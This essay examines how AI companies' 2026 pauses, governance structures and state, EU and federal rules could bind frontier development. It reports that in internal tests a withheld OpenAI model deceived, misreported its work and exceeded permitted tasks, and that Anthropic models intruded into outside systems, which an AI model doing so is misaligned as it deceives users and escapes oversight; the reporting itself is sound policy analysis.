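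OpenAI also held back because it had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability, the highest in its safety framework. The company promises in that framework to halt further development at that level until it has safeguards, so the August decision is the year's closest example of an if-then promise taking effect. The halt was only partial, as smaller-scale training continued and some work on Astra went ahead in computing environments that met new security standards.

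OpenAI did not make the pause depend on its rivals. The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* quotes Altman as saying that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime". The company reported significant costs and delays to its research. Its new monitoring adds about a fifth to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

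The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* reported that the paused training had resumed under tighter controls, but that much of the Astra work was still suspended. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had restarted the largest run on 28 August. GPT-6 Astra was on the market by the end of September. A promise to halt at the Critical level therefore delayed some work by weeks, and OpenAI itself decided when its safeguards were good enough to continue.

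The September pause was broader but shorter. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. It tested and repaired its defences during the pause, and the resumed training had no internet access.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review earlier in the year by METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's word.

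Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's pause began. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI wrote in its November essay that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. The pause lasted eleven days, about an eighth of a three-month lead, so the disadvantage was probably real but small.

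### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, because in internal tests the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, also quotes Jain as saying that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model* reports that OpenAI said the decision was separate from the incident that led to the September pause.

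This decision is better evidence of restraint than either pause, because OpenAI had already built the model, which was more capable than the one on sale, and acted on its own test results before any customer had used it. But a model that misreports its own work and ignores the limits users set is also a bad product, and releasing it would have driven some customers away. The decision therefore doesn't show that OpenAI would hold back a model that satisfied all its customers but was dangerous only to other people.

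The delay was also fairly short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 in October, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned for a new flagship. OpenAI had kept the underlying model to refine it for later versions, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

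GPT-6.2 Astra was also more dangerous in one respect. It is the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI, according to InfoCity's Russian-language article *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI tightened its monitoring and filters in response. It had set its bar for how a model behaves, so a model could clear the bar and still have more dangerous abilities than the one it replaced.

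### Anthropic's delays

In its first and longest delay, Anthropic held back Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, from February to June. When it announced the model in April, it said Mythos was too dangerous to release to the public and gave access only to selected organisations. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group gained access the same day despite this restriction.

Amodei later said the decision had used up much of Anthropic's lead, but any loss is hard to see in its sales. Revenue grew faster in the second quarter, most of which fell within the delay, than in the third. The delay may have hurt sales afterwards, when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to OpenAI's, but nobody can separate its effect from everything else that happened that summer.

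In late July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had intruded into the systems of three organisations during tests. A month later, it wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside evaluations of hacking ability and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. As at OpenAI, the restraint followed the incident.

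Amodei said that the decision to move pretraining from November to January, by contrast, was not prompted by any security incident or credible concern about one. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security and alignment work by January. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

Anthropic made other changes alongside the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and similar work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. It is now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. It also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Moving the staff may be a bigger sacrifice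 than the six-week delay, because the training run will start eventually but those people may not return to their old work.

Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for capabilities research is the only one of these measures designed to slow the use of AI in building better AI. During the wait, Anthropic loses about a day and a half of work if the new model makes research 10% faster than the old one did, and two weeks of work if it doubles the speed. The rule therefore slows Anthropic most when a new model is much better than the last, which is also when people most need time to study it.

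The rule also concerns something important. METR estimated that around 80% of the recent acceleration inside Anthropic probably came from the company's own use of AI. But Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, so by his own standard the voluntary version is only a first step.

### What sceptics doubt

Most of the criticism concerns the pretraining delay, which is the hardest part for outsiders to check. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and the company alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough to begin pretraining. Tech Trenches contrasts the delay with an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same, and says the new version "drops the rivals and keeps the exit". That description is fair, but dropping the rivals was an improvement because the earlier pledge might never have taken effect, while this one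 did.

The blog also points out that no product release was late. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before Amodei's essay. Smaller-scale research also continued, so the delay probably slowed Anthropic by less than the full six weeks. The continued research matters less for the delay's stated purpose, because better protection for the model's weights is valuable however much research the company does while installing it.

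Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's warnings keep coming close to product launches and fundraising, but admits that it can't prove anyone timed them. The coincidence is weak evidence, because Anthropic released models on two dates, filed its prospectus and listed its shares between late September and the end of November, so every day in that period was within two and a half weeks of one of those events. Mythos is a better argument against the idea that Anthropic delays models for publicity, since the company held it back for four months and Amodei described the cost only afterwards, in a post on X.

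The doubts about the 14-day rule are harder to answer. Tech Trenches finds no sign in Amodei's essay that anyone checks that the 14 days are observed, logs which jobs used the new model or publishes the log. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge what counts as safety research. But thezvi writes that the labs have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Similarly, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

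Other critics think a company that slows down alone helps the rest. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a reposted article hostile to Anthropic, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Google says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding ability. Google didn't stop, but its November releases are weak evidence of how it responded to Anthropic's delay, because it must have trained those models before Amodei announced the delay. Any effect on Google's behaviour, in either direction, would show up in 2027.

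Amodei replies that six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company three months ahead of its nearest rival, a complete stop of six weeks would use up half the lead. Anthropic's stop was partial, so the loss must have been smaller. Amodei's claim is still plausible, given how many people the company moved to other work.

Anthropic could easily answer much of the criticism. Months before each large training run, it could give an outside evaluator the planned start date and the conditions for starting. The evaluator could later confirm, without publishing any secrets, whether the run began on time and whether the company had met its conditions.

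### What a longer pause would cost

The companies' own descriptions give only a rough idea of what delays cost. OpenAI described an 11-day delay as costly, and Amodei considers six weeks substantial. Both have reason to make their sacrifices sound large to the public, but little reason to do so with their investors.

The table gives a rough calculation for a company that stops improving its models entirely while its rivals continue. It assumes the nearest American rival starts three months behind and the best Chinese developer seven months behind, which is the average gap in Epoch AI's figures. The sales figure is 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, about the share that came from recent models.

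| Length of halt | Position against the American rival | Position against the Chinese developer | Sales at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.5 months ahead | 5.5 months ahead | $6 billion |
| 3 months | Level | 4 months ahead | $13 billion |
| 6 months | 3 months behind | 1 month ahead | $27 billion |
| 12 months | 9 months behind | 5 months behind | $54 billion |

The sales figures are upper limits on the loss from a short halt, but they could be too low for a year-long halt because they leave out growth. A company could recover some of the loss by using its idle training chips to serve customers.

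The calculation suggests that a leading company could delay for about three months and still stay ahead of its American rival, though with a smaller lead. After that it would fall behind, and most of its revenue would start to depend on models that are worse than those customers can get elsewhere. Amodei's account of the four-month Mythos delay fits this pattern.

If the leading American companies all stopped together, only their lead over Chinese companies would matter. Amodei thinks that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. thezvi puts the American lead higher than Amodei does and thinks the United States has other ways to restrain China, so on his view a longer halt would do less damage. Epoch AI's figures can't settle this because the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. After a joint halt of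 six months, American companies could be anywhere from two months behind to eight months ahead.

Strict limits might require much longer pauses than anyone tried in 2026. Karnofsky thought that unless the whole industry slowed down, meeting the security requirements in Anthropic's old policy could require a pause of years, which is longer than any company's lead over its competitors.

### Case-by-case judgements

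| Decision | Length | What prompted it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | Since February | A customer's demand | Two existing limits on use |
| Anthropic holds back Mythos | About 4 months | The model's hacking abilities | Judgement |
| OpenAI pauses training in August | 2 weeks, longer for some work | An incident and a capability threshold | Partly a written promise |
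| Anthropic pauses riskier training environments | Several weeks | Incidents | Judgement |
| OpenAI pauses training in September | 11 days | An incident | Judgement |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | 7 weeks to its successor | Internal tests | Judgement |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | At least 6 weeks | No incident, by its own account | Judgement |

The Pentagon dispute was the only case in which a company kept to a limit it had set beforehand after a powerful customer had named the penalty for doing so. Among decisions about building models, the August pause came closest, because OpenAI had written down in advance what it would do at the Critical level. In the other cases, the companies decided how much delay was justified as the situation arose.

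In these cases, developers interrupted training already under way only after something had gone wrong. Otherwise, they delayed a release or the start of a new run. Managers may find it easier to delay a plan than to stop expensive work that seems to be going well, but with so few cases the pattern could also be chance. The pretraining delay also came only months after Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems, so even if no incident directly prompted it, the company had recently learned what could go wrong.

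A company that uses judgement can respond to problems its written thresholds don't cover. OpenAI's framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, but the main problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was its behaviour, so a company that only followed its written thresholds might have released it. But judgement also gives rivals and the public little basis for predicting what a company will do. They could not have told from OpenAI's 11-day stop in September whether it would stop for six months if that put it behind Google.

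None of the delays to training or release clearly required a company to fall behind and stay behind. Anthropic's decision in January could come closer to that. The company has promised to wait longer if its security and alignment work isn't good enough, and OpenAI and Google have both released new flagship models since Anthropic made its original plan.

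## Binding a company from within

In January, Anthropic's own managers will decide whether its security and alignment work is good enough to begin pretraining. A company that wanted to make its limits harder to drop could write them into its charter, give power to independent trustees, describe them to investors or protect staff who report breaches. Such a device works best if it meets the four tests of a commitment: outsiders can detect a breach, a breach would hurt the company more than it helps, rivals face the same rule and managers cannot change it. None of these devices meets the third test, because a company's own measures don't bind its rivals.

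### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI's business are both public benefit corporations, companies whose directors pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its public purpose, according to the prospectus quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

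Directors of an ordinary company can also delay a product for safety if they can defend the delay as good for the business in the long run. They risk losing in court when they openly put another goal first. In 2010, a Delaware court struck down a defence that Craigslist's controlling shareholders had adopted against eBay, partly because they wanted to protect a culture of community service rather than the value of the shares. Directors of a public benefit corporation can give such a reason openly.

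But directors don't have to strike any particular balance. If a model's filters need two more months of work, the board can delay the release because a pandemic would harm billions of people. It can also release the model now because the revenue pays for safety research and the model speeds up work on vaccines. Delaware law protects either decision if the directors are informed, have no personal interest in the outcome, and have made a choice that a sensible person might approve.

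Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, so someone whom a dangerous model might kill has no standing unless they own stock. The people suing must hold at least 2% of the shares in a private company, but $2 million worth is enough in a listed one. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* gives Anthropic's closing price on 30 November as $106.45. At that price, $2 million buys about 19,000 shares, while 2% of the company would cost roughly $36 billion. The listing therefore makes such lawsuits possible for a wealthy critic or a charity. They would still be very hard to win, and a shareholder angry about lost sales has the same right to sue.

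Companies can also give up public benefit corporation status. Delaware's default rules require a board decision and a majority of shareholder votes. xAI gave up the status in Nevada in 2024, and the change attracted little notice until CNBC reported it more than a year later.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust exists to give control of most of Anthropic's board to people with no financial stake in the company. It has five trustees when full. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The trust owns a single Class T share, which pays nothing but lets the trustees elect and remove the directors in four of the seven board seats.

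The trust's majority on the board has been fragile. Ewan Kingston, a business ethicist, says it began in April 2026, when the trustees appointed Vas Narasimhan. Jay Kreps resigned as a director in May, and loops pointed out in October that the trustees had still not replaced him. That left three directors elected by the trust and three by shareholders, and Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie.

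Accounts differ on what the trustees can block. Before Anthropic published its prospectus, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German translation of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that they could stop important decisions. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which draws on the final prospectus, describes a smaller role in which the trust appoints directors and gives advice but does not set strategy or run the company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can't dismiss Amodei directly either.

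The charter in force before the listing entitled the trust to advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. The Responsible Scaling Policy also requires the trustees' approval for some Risk Reports, but the Board can remove that requirement. So to stop a training run, the trustees would have to learn about it, persuade or replace the directors, and rely on the directors to overrule management. That could easily take longer than the three weeks separating the company in the opening example from its rival.

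The trustees may also find it hard to judge when to intervene. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four serving in October: the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. thezvi calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, which seems fair. These trustees could probably recognise a conflict of interest, but they would need expert help to tell whether a model was hiding its abilities.

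Whether the trust can resist the company depends on who can overrule it. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate it. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees can now overrule it together. Employees vote through special shares, which thezvi says they receive almost entirely in proportion to the stock they pledge to charity. This protects the trust from investors who want faster growth, but it also lets the people the trust is supposed to check override it if enough of their colleagues agree.

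### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's board had much more direct power in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The directors had no duty to increase profits, and nobody disputed their right to fire him. Yet he was back within five days, after pressure from Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff, as Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts. Nearly all the employees, many of whom owned valuable shares, had threatened to leave. Most of the directors who had voted against him left the board. The directors had formal control of the company, but they could not run it without its staff, computers and money.

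OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the business and the power to appoint and remove all the company's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to oppose the change after OpenAI accepted several conditions. On safety and security, the directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the Foundation can require safeguards and can halt a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board, and OpenAI must give notice before making significant changes to its governance.

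For decisions about catastrophic risk, OpenAI's foundation seems to matter more, at least on paper, than Anthropic's duty to balance interests, although Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) called Anthropic's duty the bigger deal. OpenAI's directors must leave profit out of these decisions, while Anthropic's must weigh it against safety. OpenAI's committee can also stop a release itself, whereas Anthropic's trustees generally have to work through the directors.

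But the conditions have gaps. Even directors who disregard profit could accept the marginal-risk argument, because they could sincerely believe that OpenAI's mission requires it to stay ahead of a more careless rival. The power to halt releases also comes too late to prevent harm from a model that OpenAI is already using internally. And when the restructuring took effect, almost everyone on the Foundation's board also sat on the company's, so the Foundation's directors were largely supervising themselves.

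The main advantage of these conditions over a safety framework is that OpenAI's managers cannot drop them alone. The managers can, however, ask the attorneys general to relax them. A critic interviewed by Fortune said he would not be surprised to see OpenAI do so if its structure made it hard to list its shares at a good price.

### What the listing changed

Anthropic's listing on 19 November gave its seven founders 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters through a single Class F share. Any four of them can decide how to cast that vote, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. The founders own only about a tenth of the company, but issuing more stock can't dilute their voting power. If the number of founders remaining stays below three for 90 days, that power ends and a 450-day transition follows. The trust would keep its seats on the board, and public shareholders would elect the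 other directors.

Public shareholders therefore can't vote to make Anthropic move faster or be more careful. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* gives the example of Meta, where activist shareholders tried for years to raise child safety at annual meetings. Meta resisted them, and in August agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue.

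Shareholders can still apply pressure by selling. Each founder has about 240 million shares, counting options, worth around $26 billion at the end of November. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, so a 10% fall in the share price would cost each of them roughly $500 million that they intend to keep and the causes they support about $2 billion. A founder who expects the donated money to save lives might find the second loss harder to accept.

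So far, investors haven't punished restraint, and the listing raised $81 billion, about three times the sales that a six-month halt would put at risk by the earlier rough estimate. Anthropic can afford to wait longer than before, even with its enormous computing bills.

### What Anthropic told investors

In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*. It also warned that it might give up business opportunities for its public purpose, and that it might have to withdraw or retrain models already in use "at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. These warnings make restraint easier because investors who read them can hardly claim later that a costly delay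 surprised them.

Other parts of the prospectus point the other way. thezvi reads it as making recursive self-improvement the core of Anthropic's business plan, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. He also finds no willingness to slow down unless the whole industry does. The 14-day rule that Amodei announced five weeks later went slightly further. But a company that has sold $81 billion of shares on such a plan will find it harder to tell investors that the plan has become too dangerous.

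Under American securities law, people who bought shares in an offering can sue the company over an important false statement in the prospectus without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. If the truth came out and Anthropic's shares fell 20% below the offering price, investors would lose about $16 billion on $81 billion of stock. That is more than the $13 billion of sales that a three-month halt might put at risk, so Anthropic has a strong reason to describe its delays truthfully.

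It has no comparable reason to continue them. If Anthropic cancelled the delay and said so, its earlier statement that it had delayed pretraining would still be true. Cautious promises also carry less legal risk. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it "cannot assure" them it will achieve its purpose. That warning makes the company harder to sue if it fails. A lawyer reviewing a prospectus would probably advise against promising "never" to do something.

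Such lawsuits also tend to come after the harm. In 2010, an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. Shareholders sued, claiming that Massey had misled them about its safety record, and the company's new owner agreed to pay them $265 million. If the harm were a pandemic or a loss of control over AI, courts might no longer exist to hear such a case.

### Staff who can speak or leave

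Employees often know about a broken promise long before trustees or shareholders do. A California law in force since January 2026 protects staff at frontier developers who report catastrophic dangers, but mainly those whose jobs involve managing such risks. The listing widens protection in one respect, because federal law forbids listed companies to retaliate against employees who report suspected securities fraud. Regulators also pay rewards for information that leads to large penalties. An engineer who knew that Anthropic had secretly begun pretraining in December could report that it was misleading investors, but would have no such fraud to report if Anthropic had openly abandoned the delay.

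Companies can use contracts to keep staff quiet. In 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused even though he believed it would cost his family about 85% of its wealth. OpenAI dropped the practice after the story appeared. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some agreements, and one of its founders said that summer that the company would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns. Anthropic added a similar promise to its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024. A promise in each employee's contract would be stronger than one in a policy, because the company could not revise it without that employee's consent.

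Resignations draw attention but seldom stop a project. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and soon joined Anthropic, a competitor whose founders had also left OpenAI. When cautious people leave a company, it loses some of its internal critics, and those who left may start another competitor.

A mass resignation is a much more serious threat, as OpenAI's directors found in 2023, but the staff were then resisting the board, and many of them stood to lose money if the company fell apart. Owning shares gives employees a reason to keep quiet, since a researcher with $10 million in stock loses $1 million if a disclosure cuts the price by 10%. It can also make them more independent if they are able to sell. In 2025, Anthropic let longer-serving staff sell up to $2 million of their shares each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic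 staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*, and someone with $2 million in cash can more easily afford to resign.

| Device | Can outsiders detect a breach? | What would a breach cost? | Who can change the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benefit status | Rarely, because almost any balance complies | A lawsuit the company would probably win | The board and a majority of votes |
| Anthropic's trust | Only if the trustees find out and speak up | Directors could lose their seats | The founders and employees together |
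| OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general | Sometimes, through the committee or the states | Legal action by the states | OpenAI, if the attorneys general agree |
| Statements in a prospectus | Often only after a lawsuit or a leak | Possibly billions, but only for false statements | Managers can change the plan if they disclose it |
| Staff | Yes, if someone is willing to report it | Bad publicity and resignations | Managers, except for rights set by law or contract |

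### A clause that managers cannot waive

A stronger device would combine a precise rule with someone outside management who can enforce it. Suppose Anthropic added a clause to its charter forbidding it to start any pretraining run above a stated amount of computing power until an outside auditor had certified its security. Only an independent trustee could waive the clause, and the trustee would have to publish the reasons within a week. Changing the clause would also require the trustee's consent. This consent requirement has a precedent in the charter in force before the listing, which loops found did not allow anyone to convert the trust's special share into ordinary stock without the trust's agreement.

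In the earlier example, Anthropic had a three-month lead and five months of safety work left, and the current policy would probably have let its executives go ahead. If the auditor would not certify the security until that work was finished, the clause would require the executives to ask the trustee for permission, which the trustee could refuse. The founders could not use their 50.1% of the vote to remove the clause. If the company started training anyway, the trustee could ask a court to stop it, and executives who defied the order would risk punishment for contempt.

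The clause would work only if the trustee could discover a breach. In the earlier two-firm game, a company gains 2 by racing alone. Suppose the trustee catches a forbidden run with probability *p*, and a company that is caught loses that gain and the 1 it has already spent on the run. The average payoff from breaking the rule is then 2(1 − *p*) − *p*. If the trustee catches one breach in four, this is 1.25 and cheating is worthwhile. If the trustee catches three in four, it is −0.25. The trustee would therefore need access to training logs and computing bills, perhaps through an embedded evaluator.

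The clause would be difficult to draft because it would have to prevent evasion without stopping harmless work. A company could split a large run into several smaller ones, train the model through a partner, or sell its research to a new company with a different charter. An auditor's standard might also become outdated, and a trustee who was too cautious could block a model that would have saved lives. The government could still try to compel the company to supply a model, as it threatened to do in the Pentagon dispute. And if most of the staff followed their managers to a competitor, the trustee might be left in control of a company with few employees.

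Adopting the clause might be easier than enforcing it. Once the board had proposed a charter amendment, the founders would normally have enough votes to pass it without public shareholders. But they would have to give up some of the control the listing had just secured for them.

The clause would not slow anyone else down. As Anthropic's lead shrank, its executives would probably ask for a waiver, arguing that a less careful company was about to overtake them. An independent trustee could judge that claim without worrying about the share price, but if the claim was true, refusing the waiver might make the world less safe.

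## Binding all competitors at once

A law that covered every developer would weaken the case for a waiver, because less careful rivals would have to wait too. The American laws passed so far do much less, mostly requiring each company to publish its own rules and follow them.

### Laws that hold a company to its own words

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have revenue above $500 million a year. These companies must publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and regularly send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

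SB 53 lets each company decide what to promise in its framework. If the framework requires filters that block 95% of dangerous requests, the company cannot legally release a model whose filters block only 80%. But if the framework requires only that executives consider the test results, it can legally release the same model once they have done so.

A company can also legally weaken its framework and then comply with the weaker version. It has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change, but no official has to approve the change. On a plain reading of the law, the company in the opening example could change its rule today, release the model tomorrow and explain why after its rival's launch, as long as it didn't claim in the meantime that the old rule still applied.

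Companies can keep their stronger promises out of the document they write to comply with the law. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. California would find it harder to enforce a promise that appears only in the scaling policy, though a false statement about keeping it could still break the law.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with similar duties, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would also have set a real limit by banning the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban. Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes all three laws as transparency laws and explains that Anthropic supported them while the risks were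 still too unclear for stricter rules. He now wants binding regulation.

California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine it up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so fines of this size would hardly affect a decision about a release. A lawsuit by a state's attorney general might affect the decision, because customers and employees would hear about it.

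The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. It could easily bring a case against a company that advertised a safety test it had skipped. But the claim has to matter to consumers' choices, and the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first offence. Openly changing a policy also isn't deceptive in itself. In 2004, the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, for applying a weaker privacy policy to data it had collected under a stronger one. Gateway's customers had already handed over their data because of the stronger policy. When a developer weakens its framework before it trains the next model, few customers have already given something up because of the old framework.

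Federal prosecutors received new guidance on 3 December about how to judge the compliance programmes of businesses that build or use AI. According to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026), the guidance emphasises independent testing, continuous monitoring and limits on what AI systems may do without approval. It may influence how prosecutors treat a company they already suspect of misconduct, but it isn't a new criminal law.

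Of the four tests of a commitment, the state laws do best on detection, because regular reports and the ban on false statements make a secret breach risky. The penalties are far too small. The laws cover all large developers, but each developer follows its own promises, so a careful company has no assurance that its rivals have accepted the same limit. Each developer can also change its own rules.

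### Europe's minimum standard

The EU AI Act is stricter because a company cannot comply merely by keeping promises it chose for itself. It covers companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU, which by default means models trained with more than 10^25 operations. These companies must test the models, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break them.

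The Act does not specify how much risk is acceptable. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives companies a way to show that they comply with the Act. A company that signs the code must set criteria for acceptable risk in advance, allow a safety margin, and proceed only if the model meets the criteria. Otherwise, it must take measures such as restricting the model, withdrawing it or not releasing it.

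The code also makes less allowance for rivals' behavior than the companies' own frameworks do. A signatory may test a model less if it is no more dangerous than an existing one, but only if the existing model's risks are acceptable and the signatory knows enough about that model to judge. A signatory therefore could not use a reckless competitor's model to justify less testing.

Signatories still write their own criteria for acceptable risk, so a company could try to set them by comparison with its rivals. The Commission could challenge this, but California has no power to reject a framework for being too weak. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed only its safety chapter. Meta refused to sign but still has to obey the Act.

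The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is higher. Three per cent of annual turnover is about 11 days' revenue. A company that matched Anthropic's third-quarter revenue every quarter would pay at most $2 billion. By the earlier estimate, a three-month halt would put up to $13 billion of its sales at risk. The lost profit would be smaller because serving customers costs money. But if profit were half of those sales, the company could lose $6.5 billion by waiting, which is more than the $2 billion maximum fine for breaking the law.

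If regulators caught one breach in four, the expected fine would be $500 million. To outweigh a gain of $6.5 billion at that detection rate, the fine would have to exceed $26 billion, or almost 40% of annual revenue. Fast growth weakens the fine further, because the fine is based on the previous year's revenue. If revenue has tripled since then, the maximum fine equals less than four days of current revenue.

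The Commission can also restrict a model or order it off the European market, which is a better deterrent than a fine. If a company made a fifth of its sales in Europe, withdrawing its recent models there would put about $200 million of sales a week at risk, and after ten weeks the total would exceed the maximum fine. But the Act mainly covers models on the European market, so it gives the Commission little power over a model that a company uses only for its own research in the United States.

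### What Amodei wants Congress to require

Amodei's November essay proposes five principles for a federal law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describe the principles in detail.

Companies would have to assess risks when they start training a frontier model, when they start using it internally, and when they release it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for biological, cybersecurity, loss-of-control and national security risks. Regulators could block the training, internal use or release of any model that posed an unacceptable risk. Every frontier company would also have to let evaluators work inside the company, in an arrangement similar to bank supervision.

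The remaining two principles concern speed. Under the first, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor. Safety work would be exempt, and an agency could extend the wait. Under the second, regulators could block models that crossed capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power. He proposes no values for the thresholds and would leave them to a qualified agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models.

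The power to block matters most for an absolute limit. A company can weigh an expected fine against the profit from going ahead, but a blocking order takes that profit away. The order can also come before any harm is done.

Amodei's position has become stricter since June, when his proposal allowed for blocking a model's deployment but not its training. That would have left a company free to build a dangerous model and use it in its own research. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the June framework covered developers that used more than 10^25 operations to train a model and either earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. Quartz (2026) reports that the framework's penalties would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

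The details of a blocking power can make it almost useless. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework in which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them, and in which developers could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Suppose an agency with one team needs six weeks per model and has a 60-day deadline. If four companies submit models in the same week, the agency finishes one evaluation in time, and the other three companies can release their models without one.

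Like Anthropic's 14-day rule, the waiting period would slow a company most when its new model is much better at research than the previous one. If the new model doubles the speed of research, a 90-day wait delays the next model by 45 days. But regulators would need to see which model did which research, and a company could try to label capabilities work as safety work.

Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and he wants companies to remain liable for negligence even if they follow the rules. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had taken a slightly different position in June, accepting that Congress could override state safety laws if it passed a federal law at least as strong as the one the paper proposed.

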